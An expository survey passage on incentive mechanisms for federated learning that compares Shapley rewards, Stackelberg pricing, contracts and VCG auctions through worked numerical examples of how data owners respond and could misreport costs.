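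Those departures are surprising because the owners were alike, and under the theorem for identical owners, none should want to leave. The test probably only approximated an equilibrium. The owners' contributions kept shifting, the Shapley values were estimated from 300 sampled orders, and real accuracy doesn't rise smoothly with every added image. For the refund-and-tax rule, Alkarmi and colleagues found the best contributions by searching a grid, so the experiment doesn't show whether owners exchanging messages would reach them.

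Some data makes the shared model worse for others, for example when a hospital records cases under a different clinical protocol or adds heavy noise to protect privacy. In this setting, the refund-and-tax rule makes staying at least as good for an owner as leaving exactly when its data doesn't harm the others on balance, under some technical conditions. The tax grows with the harm, so an owner whose data is harmful on balance would do better to leave, which is also better for the group.

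Under the Shapley rule, whether an owner stays also depends on how the others' data affects it. In a simulated federation of four, the others' data slightly harmed one owner. The Shapley rule compensated that owner, so it stayed even when its own data mildly harmed the others. When the others' data helped that owner, it stayed only if its own data gave them a definite benefit.

### Shapley rewards for honest data

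Both rules assume that the server knows how much each owner contributed and how useful the data was. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, try to combine Shapley rewards with a reason to submit honest data. In their setting, a few organisations submit data to a trusted mediator, and four conditions define fairness:

- An owner whose data adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
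- Two owners who add equally to every group receive equal rewards.
- An owner's reward doesn't fall when it adds at least as much to every group as before.
- The reward rises when the owner adds more to some group and no less to any other.

The Shapley value meets all four. So do other averages that give some weight to groups of every size.

The mediator scores data against a validation set that it keeps hidden from the owners. The value of a dataset is how much learning from it raises the log probability that the model assigns to the validation set. This works for Bayesian models, which start from a shared prior belief and update it with the data.

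Suppose a hospital has seen eight patients with a certain symptom, six of whom had a disease, and the prior treats every disease rate as equally likely. The model then gives the next such patient a 70% chance of disease. The hospital also believes 70%, so for one hidden patient, it expects the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome to be 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. If it submits every record three times, the model's estimate rises to 73% and the expected score falls to −0.613. Duplication makes the model more confident than the evidence justifies, so an owner who doesn't know the hidden cases should expect to lose by it.

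The difficult step is extending this to the Shapley value, which also depends on other owners' data. An owner's contribution to a group is the group's value with the owner minus its value without the owner, and the owner can't affect the latter. If the others submit honest data, honest data from this owner gives the group the highest expected value. This holds for every group, so honesty also maximizes the owner's expected Shapley value, which averages these contributions. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy as it is for costs under VCG.

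A simpler reward would score each owner's data alone. Honesty would then be each owner's best choice whatever the others submitted, but redundant data would earn too much. Sim and colleagues show this with three owners: the first held 400 data points, the second held 300 unique points, and the third held 250 points copied from the first. Scored alone, the third owner's data was worth slightly more than the second's (0.135 against 0.131). The Shapley values reversed the order, giving the third owner 0.042 and the second 0.049. Even so, the third owner received 86% as much as the second, because the Shapley value also counts groups without the first owner, where the copies are not redundant.

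In 2020, Chen, Shen and Zheng proposed paying each owner for how well its data predicts the others' data. But with only two owners, their formula always gives both the same reward, however much better one dataset is. By contrast, the Shapley values were 0.098 and 0.066 when one owner held 400 data points and the other 300.

Sim and colleagues tested their rewards on four datasets, including heart disease records and images of blood cells, with three owners in the main experiments. One owner either told the truth or tried one of five tricks:

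- withholding half its data
- corrupting the outcomes
- submitting everything three times
- adding fake records
- adding noise to the measurements

That owner got its highest Shapley value on every dataset when it was honest. The guarantee weakened when Sim and colleagues added noise to the hidden test cases. With enough noise, withholding or corrupting data sometimes scored better than honesty, because a less confident model does better on noisy cases.

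If the mediator fits rewards to its budget using a scaling factor that depends on the submissions, the proof of truthfulness no longer works. The mediator can instead fix the factor beforehand and cap each reward, but then owners whose rewards would exceed the cap have no strict reason to be honest. In one test with a cap, an owner received the same maximum reward for tripling its data as for submitting honest data.

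Privacy rules may also leave the mediator without a validation set. It can then set aside part of each owner's data as test cases, but it must not score an owner on that owner's own test cases. Otherwise the owner could choose its remaining data to predict them well, and in experiments this raised dishonest owners' rewards. Excluding those cases keeps honesty an equilibrium, but it breaks the fairness condition because owners who contribute equally can receive different rewards. With three owners, for example, A is scored on test cases from B and C, while B is scored on those from A and C.

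Bad test cases can also lower other owners' rewards. When one owner in the experiments added fake records, some of them ended up in its test cases, and the other two owners' rewards fell. The dishonest owner's reward fell too, but a firm that competes with the others might accept that.

The rewards also ignore what the data cost to supply, so the mediator can't tell from them whether the data were worth buying. Sim and colleagues assume that each owner submits only one dataset, because the Shapley value would otherwise reward owners for submitting copies. They point to a variant, proposed by Han and colleagues in 2022, under which submitting copies lowers an owner's total reward. They leave federated learning to future work, because training in rounds on data that the mediator can't see makes strict honesty harder to guarantee.

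## Stackelberg pricing: the server posts terms and the owners respond

VCG and Shapley payments both start from what owners report. In a Stackelberg game, the server instead announces what it will pay, and each owner decides how much to supply. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (2026) describes such leader-follower models as widely used in federated learning. Owners can't lie about their costs because they don't report them, but the server still needs to know those costs to choose a good price.

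### Solving the game backwards

The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm moves first. The *leader* commits to a choice, and the *followers* see it and respond. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, each follower makes its best response to the leader's choice, and the leader makes the best choice given how the followers would respond to each option. Backward induction, which works out the followers' responses first, is the usual way to find the equilibrium.

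Suppose a server earns 4√D from a total of D units of data, and each of two owners can supply x units at a cost of x².

1. At a price of p per unit, an owner gains px − x². This is largest at x = p/2.
2. The server therefore expects p units in total. It earns 4√p and pays p × p = p².
3. Its profit, 4√p − p², is largest at p = 1.

Each owner supplies 0.5 units, receives 0.5 and gains 0.25. The server earns 4 and keeps 3.

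Tu and colleagues define the equilibrium so that the leader's choice is best while the follower's choice stays fixed. This ignores the leader's ability to influence the follower by moving first. A price of 1 would fail their test, because a server that was sure of getting 0.5 units from each owner would pay nothing. The server pays 1 because it knows that a lower price would bring in less data.

The server usually leads, but Zeng and colleagues describe a game by Feng in which several phones lead by setting prices and the model's owner follows by deciding what to buy. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019) describes a game of this kind in which updates with valuable information sell for higher prices.

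Under VCG, the server would ask the two owners for their costs and choose the quantities that maximize surplus, which are 0.79 units from each. With only one owner, the maximum surplus would be 3, so each owner's marginal contribution is 0.78.

| | Stackelberg price | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| Data from each owner | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Revenue | 4.00 | 5.04 |
| Payment to each owner | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Gain of each owner | 0.25 | 0.78 |
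| Server keeps | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| Social surplus | 3.50 | 3.78 |

### Why a profit-seeking leader buys too little

At a price of 1, a little more data would cost the owners about 1 per unit to supply and would be worth about 2 per unit to the server. The server doesn't buy it because it would have to raise the price of every unit, including those it already gets for 1, which brings its cost for the extra data up to 2 per unit. Economists call a buyer in this position a monopsonist.

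The loss comes from the server setting the price too low, not from posting a price. If the server posted 1.59, each owner would supply the efficient 0.79 units and gain 0.63, and the server would keep 2.52. That is more than it keeps under VCG but less than the 3 it gets by underpaying. A server that knew the costs exactly could do better than with any price per unit by making each owner a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 0.63 for 0.79 units. It would then keep the entire surplus of 3.78.

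A leader never plans to run a deficit, because it can always offer nothing. This is an advantage over VCG when owners are complements. In the example where all three hospitals are essential and VCG pays out 280 from a revenue of 130, a leader that knew the costs of 10, 20 and 25 could offer each hospital slightly more than its cost and keep almost 75. It could still lose money if the model earned less than expected.

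### What the leader has to know

The price of 1 is best only if each owner's cost is x². If the cost were 2x², the owners would supply half as much at any price, and the best price would be 1.26. The server can try to learn the costs by asking the owners, by watching how they respond, or by offering a choice of contracts.

If the server asks owners for their costs, they again have an incentive to lie. Suppose owner 1 reports a cost of 2x² when its true cost is x². The server expects less data from it and raises the price to about 1.10. Owner 1 then supplies 0.55 units and gains 0.30 instead of 0.25. Under VCG, the same lie would lower its gain from 0.78 to 0.62. The lie also raises the surplus from 3.50 to 3.59, because the server's original price was too low.

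The server could insist that an owner supply the amount its stated cost implies. Owner 1 would then have to supply only 0.28 units, and doubling its stated cost would reduce its gain to 0.23. But it would still benefit from a smaller exaggeration, since overstating its cost by 20% would give it a gain of 0.258.

In *Federated Learning for Edge Networks* (2019), the leader is a mobile network's base station. It offers a reward, sees how much computing power the phones devote to training, and keeps adjusting the reward until the model is accurate enough. In the example, the server could learn an owner's cost from a single trial. If it offers 0.8 and the owner supplies 0.4, it can work out that the owner's cost is x². But an owner who understands the purpose of the trial might supply only 0.2. The owner would lose 0.04 in that round, and the server would conclude that the owner's cost was twice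 as high and raise the price to 1.10. The owner would then gain 0.05 in every later round until the server corrected its estimate.

When the server doesn't know the owners' costs, it can offer several contracts and let each owner choose one. Suppose contributing x units costs an owner either x² or 2x², and the server offers to pay 0.9 for 0.8 units or 0.35 for 0.4 units. A low-cost owner takes the larger contract, because it gains 0.26 from that one and 0.19 from the smaller. A high-cost owner takes the smaller contract, because it would lose 0.38 on the larger one and gains 0.03 on the smaller. Each owner's choice therefore reveals its cost. To keep the low-cost owner from taking the smaller contract, the server has to leave it a gain of at least 0.19 on the larger one. The server also has to know roughly which costs are possible. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* reports simulations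 in which contracts left the model owner with more profit than a Stackelberg game.

Papers on Stackelberg pricing often call their designs "incentive compatible", but the term may not mean that honest reporting is best. Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, prove that each owner has a best response to the server's choice and that taking part never makes it worse off. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, use "incentive compatibility" to mean individual rationality, the condition that owners' utilities are not negative. Neither property gives an owner a reason to state its cost honestly. Both hold in the two-owner example, yet owner 1 still gains by doubling its stated cost.

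### Paying for computing power and participation

In ordinary federated training, the server waits for every phone before it updates the model, so one slow phone delays the whole round. Early work therefore paid phones for speed. In *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (Sarikaya and Ercetin, 2019), the server offers a price for each unit of processing power a phone devotes to training. A phone's energy cost rises with the square of that power, so its best response is to supply power in proportion to the price, as in the two-owner example. The server's goal is to keep rounds short within a budget B.

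When all K phones are alike and the server cares enough about speed to spend the whole budget, the best price is

price = √(2Bκc/K)

where κ measures how much energy the phone's chip uses and c is the number of processor cycles the task needs. Each phone then receives an equal share of the budget.

The formula shows why hiring more phones can slow training down. If the server hires 16 phones instead of 4 with the same budget, the price halves and so does each phone's power. The server also has to wait for the slowest of all 16. Sarikaya and Ercetin assume that training times vary randomly around each phone's average, following an exponential distribution, which makes the average round about 3.2 times as long. But more phones bring more varied data, so the model needs fewer rounds. In simulations with the MNIST dataset, total training time first fell and then rose as the number of phones grew.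 The best number was larger when the budget was larger or the target error was lower.

The server needs to know κ and c for every phone. It also pays for power that it can't observe directly. Because completion times are random, an owner who is paid for high power and delivers less can blame a slow round on chance.

In 2020, Zhan and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to find both the server's price and the owners' training decisions. This method can set prices without a formula for every owner's cost, but an owner can distort what the server learns by holding back data, as in the trial at a price of 0.8.

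Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, studied a different decision, how often an owner takes part. If the server trains only with the owners it has chosen to pay, the model reflects only their data. In their scheme, the server instead pays every owner to join each round with some probability. If an owner joins half the time, the server doubles the weight of its updates. On average, the model then moves as it would if everyone joined every round, though less smoothly.

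Owners in this design may also want the model for themselves. An owner that joins with probability q gains

price × q − cost × q² + value of the improvement in the model

The server can't know the improvement before training, so it uses an upper bound on the model's error instead. The bound rises when an owner who has a lot of data, or whose data would change the model a lot, seldom joins. The server sets a separate price for each owner to minimise this bound within a fixed budget.

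The server offers higher prices to owners with higher costs, because the model would be worse without them. It offers lower prices to owners who value the model more, and those above a certain value pay the server. In one experiment with 40 owners, none paid when no owner valued the model, three paid when the average value parameter was 4,000, and five paid when it was 80,000.

Both results would also give owners a reason to lie if the server had to rely on what they report. When owners don't value the model themselves, the best price is proportional to (cost × data measure)^(2/3), where the data measure combines an owner's share of the data with the size of its training updates. An owner that doubled its stated cost would raise its price by 59%. If the other prices barely changed and the owner could increase its participation freely, its gain would be 2.5 times as large. Luo and colleagues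 suggest estimating part of the data measure from figures the owners send back, which an owner could exaggerate. An owner that wants the model would have a reason to pretend it doesn't. Luo and colleagues assume the server knows all of this and leave hidden information to future work.

They tested the prices on 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), with a laptop as the server. The table shows how many seconds training took to reach a target accuracy with the same budget.

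| Dataset | Prices from the game | Prices proportional to data size | Same price for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 668 | 759 | 871 |
| MNIST digits | 411 | 1,096 | 1,767 |
| EMNIST letters | 1,412 | 1,766 | 2,645 |

The owners' total gains were also higher than under the other two pricing schemes. The paper's introduction reports a 69% time saving on MNIST compared with a uniform price, but the table implies 77%. The time saving for reaching a target loss was 53%. The devices joined at the rates the theory predicted for each set of prices, so the experiment tested how those rates affect training, not whether real owners would choose them.

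### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Javaherian and colleagues use influence over the model as the reward instead of money. In their framework, called FLamma, the server announces a "decay factor" between 0 and 1, and each owner chooses how many epochs to train, meaning how many times to pass over its data. An owner's utility is

decay factor × closeness × epochs − cost × epochs²

where closeness is 1 minus the relative distance between the owner's model and the shared one. The best number of epochs is the decay factor times closeness, divided by twice the cost. With a closeness of 0.8 and a cost of 0.04, an owner trains for 10 epochs if the decay factor is 1 and for 2 epochs if it is 0.2.

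The server starts with a high factor and lowers it as training goes on, so that owners who dominate early gradually lose influence. For this owner, the factor that maximizes the server's utility is 1 through round 10, then falls to 0.2 by round 12 and 0.08 by round 15. By then the owner would want to train for less than one epoch, so the framework needs its minimum number of epochs. The server also has to know the owner's cost to calculate the factor.

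The measure of closeness is a more serious weakness. An owner that returns the shared model unchanged has a closeness of 1, the highest possible score, so a free-rider scores the same as an owner whose data fits the model perfectly.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, FLamma reached 56.5% accuracy when each owner held only a few kinds of image. Ordinary averaging reached 22.5%, and the best of the four alternatives reached 40.4%. FLamma's accuracy also varied less between owners, with a variance of 242 compared with 458 for the best alternative. The reported improvement of 121% is relative to a weaker method that reached 25.6%. When every owner held the same mix of images, FLamma reached 84.4% and ordinary averaging about 75%. However, the owners in these tests trained for ten local iterations instead of weighing costs against rewards. The results therefore support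 reducing dominant owners' influence over time, but give little evidence of how self-interested owners would respond.

#### Paying for balanced data

Pang and colleagues pay owners to make their data more representative. They measure an owner's imbalance by comparing its mix of categories with a reference mix. If 80% of a hospital's scans show healthy patients and the reference is half healthy and half ill, the imbalance is 0.3. Collecting more scans of ill patients until the mix is 60 to 40 lowers it to 0.1. Owners bear the cost of this effort, and the server pays

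payment = f( Q / (Φ × own imbalance² + Φ × peer's imbalance² + Υ) )

Here Q is the amount the server controls, Φ and Υ are constants that depend on the training process, and f is an increasing function. The peer is another owner picked at random. The formula comes from a limit on how much the two owners' models can differ in accuracy, which lets the server compare owners without seeing their data.

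In the experiments, f is the natural logarithm. Because ln(Q/x) = ln Q − ln x, raising Q adds the same amount to an owner's payment whatever its effort, so the formula Pang and colleagues derive for the owner's best imbalance doesn't contain Q. The server can persuade more owners to take part by raising Q, but it can't make them work harder. To do that, it would have to multiply the whole payment by a number.

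Pang and colleagues prove that, if the owners' utilities meet certain conditions, an equilibrium exists in which no owner gains by changing its effort while the others keep theirs the same. They assume that every owner has the same cost per unit of effort. In simulations on four image datasets, the utilities of four randomly chosen owners stayed fairly stable throughout training, and an owner that departed from its best effort earned less on average. The simulations confirm the calculations, but the theorem covers effort, not false reports. If the server measured the gap between two owners' models, two equally poor models would show no gap.

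#### Sharing a budget between competing owners

A leader can also announce a total budget instead of a price. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) builds on the three-layer game in *A Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). A task publisher sets the budget, and model owners divide it in proportion to the data they supply and hire workers to collect that data.

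Suppose Z units of data are worth 100 × ln(1 + Z/10) to the publisher, and each of three owners pays 1 per unit supplied. The owners compete because each one's share of the budget shrinks as the others supply more. Given a budget τ, they supply 2τ/3 units in total. Anticipating this response, the publisher does best by setting a budget of 85. Each owner then supplies 18.9 units, receives 28.3 and gains 9.4 before any fixed costs, while the publisher gains 104.7.

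The publisher needs the owners' unit costs for this calculation, and in the algorithm of Cao and colleagues the owners broadcast them. An owner gains by *understating* its cost. If one owner claims 0.5 instead of 1, the publisher raises the budget to 87.5. Under the formulas, that owner supplies 42 units and each rival supplies 14. The owner receives 52.5 and gains 10.5, while each rival's gain falls to 3.5 because the rivals believe the low claim and expect the liar to take most of the budget. The publisher's gain also rises, to 120.4.

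The workers are the least predictable part of the system. They tire as they collect more data, and Cao and colleagues train a reinforcement-learning program to decide when each worker should continue. The researchers then search for the budget at which the workers collect the amount the owner needs, update the owner's unit cost, and solve the upper game again. In a test with four owners, one dropped out after the first round and the others settled on stable amounts within about ten rounds. The publisher gained more than it did with fixed or random prices, which are weak baselines.

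In *FEDBUD* (2026), the server sets payments, and each device, as a follower, jointly chooses how much data to use in every training step and how much privacy to give up. Both are limited over the whole of training, so a device that gives up a lot of privacy in early rounds has less left to sell later.

#### Joining, buying or staying out

Under most of these designs, only owners who train get the model. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the others buy it. A non-profit platform announces a price for the model and a reward for taking part, and each client joins, buys or does neither.

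Another participant can make the model better or worse. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the error of a linear model trained by K clients:

error = (a/K²) × (sum of 1/data size over the clients) + ((K − 1)/K) × b

Here a measures the noise in the data and b measures how much clients' data differs. If b is 0, a is 300, and five clients have 300 examples each, the error is 0.20. Adding one client with 50 examples raises the error to 0.31, and adding three raises it to 0.36. The error then declines as more small clients join, falling to 0.29 with ten. Experiments with MNIST showed the same pattern, and the error peaked at four small clients.

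The formula gives every client's model equal weight, so a small client's noisy model counts as much as a large client's. If the server weighted clients by data size, as in the original method, the first small client would lower the error from 0.20 to 0.19. The harm therefore comes from the averaging rule when clients have similar data, but weighting by size doesn't remove the problem when their data differs.

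The payment rule, called SWAN, leaves everyone with the same gain. Suppose a model is worth 10 to each of 20 clients and the best plan is for five to train it at a cost of 6 each. The surplus is 200 − 30 = 170, or 8.5 per client. The other 15 clients buy the model for 1.5 each, so they gain 8.5. Their payments exactly cover a reward of 4.5 for each of the five who train, who therefore also gain 10 − 6 + 4.5 = 8.5. A worse plan gives everyone a smaller gain, so a client that considers only its own gain has a reason to move towards the best one. A Groves payment works in a similar way, by making a participant's gain rise and fall with the whole group's.

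Unlike a Groves payment, the reward refunds the client's cost, so the platform must know it. If one of the five clients could convince the platform that its cost was 8, the reported surplus would fall to 168, and that client would gain 10.4 instead of 8.5. Li and colleagues assume that clients are uncertain about one another but that the platform knows each client type's cost and amount of data.

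On 20 Raspberry Pis, SWAN produced up to 352% more surplus than the best possible result of frameworks that give the model only to those who train it, and needed up to 93% less outside money. On CIFAR-10, with a more complex model and different data for each client, the surplus was about 90% to 110% higher. Any rule that gave the model to more clients would produce much of this improvement. In the example with 20 clients, the surplus would be only 20 if only the five clients who trained the model used it. SWAN also did better than two other mechanisms that let clients buy the model, but one of these paid fixed rewards.

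### When to post a price and when to hold an auction

None of these papers tests its design against a VCG auction or any other truthful auction. They compare their designs with uniform, random or data-based prices, training methods without payments, and one another's ideas. The choice between Stackelberg pricing and a truthful auction therefore depends on the theory and on what the server knows.

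The number of owners matters a great deal. The table extends the earlier example to more owners, each with a cost of x².

| Owners | Surplus, VCG | Server keeps, VCG | Surplus, leader's price | Server keeps, leader's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.46 | 4.23 | 5.98 | 5.13 |
| 100 | 13.92 | 9.27 | 12.89 | 11.05 |

A leader that maximises profit wastes about 7% of the surplus however many owners there are. But with 100 owners, VCG payments come very close to a single price per unit, and a server that posted that price would keep 9.28, compared with 9.27 under VCG. If everyone gets the same price, lying also matters less as the number of owners grows. An owner that doubled its stated cost would raise the price by 10% with two owners, 1.7% with ten and 0.2% with a hundred. A server buying from thousands of phones could therefore post one price, adjust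 it until the last unit of data is worth what it costs, and lose little by not running an auction. Individual prices like those of Luo and colleagues don't have this protection, because an owner's claim directly affects its own price.

The server needs to know costs much more precisely for an all-or-nothing project than when owners can supply any amount. In the two-owner example, the server keeps 3 if it knows the owners' costs, 2.90 if it thinks they are twice as high as they are, and 2.93 if it thinks they are half as high. The loss is small because the owners adjust their supply to the wrong price, and profit changes little near its peak. Now suppose three hospitals are all essential to a model that earns 130, and the server knows only that each hospital's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Its most profitable offer is 32.5 to each, payable only if all three accept. They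 all accept 27% of the time, and the expected surplus is 22 out of a possible 55. VCG would achieve the full 55, but only with outside money, so it is worth paying for to a funder who cares about the model being built, such as a public health agency, but not to a firm that has to make a profit.

In the two-owner example, the server also keeps more of the surplus as a Stackelberg leader, taking 79% of the largest possible surplus compared with 59% under VCG. Owners may accept this from a company that brings its own customers. Hospitals that want the model themselves have less reason to let a profit-seeking leader set the terms, and a non-profit coordinator like the one Li and colleagues describe suits them better.

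Finally, a server that posts a price per unit must be able to measure the units it pays for. Rounds attended are easy to observe, but processing power, training epochs and the balance of a private dataset are not. VCG auctions have this problem too, because a winner can deliver less than it promised. But a Stackelberg server pays for every unit, so an owner that can inflate the count has an incentive to do so in every round.
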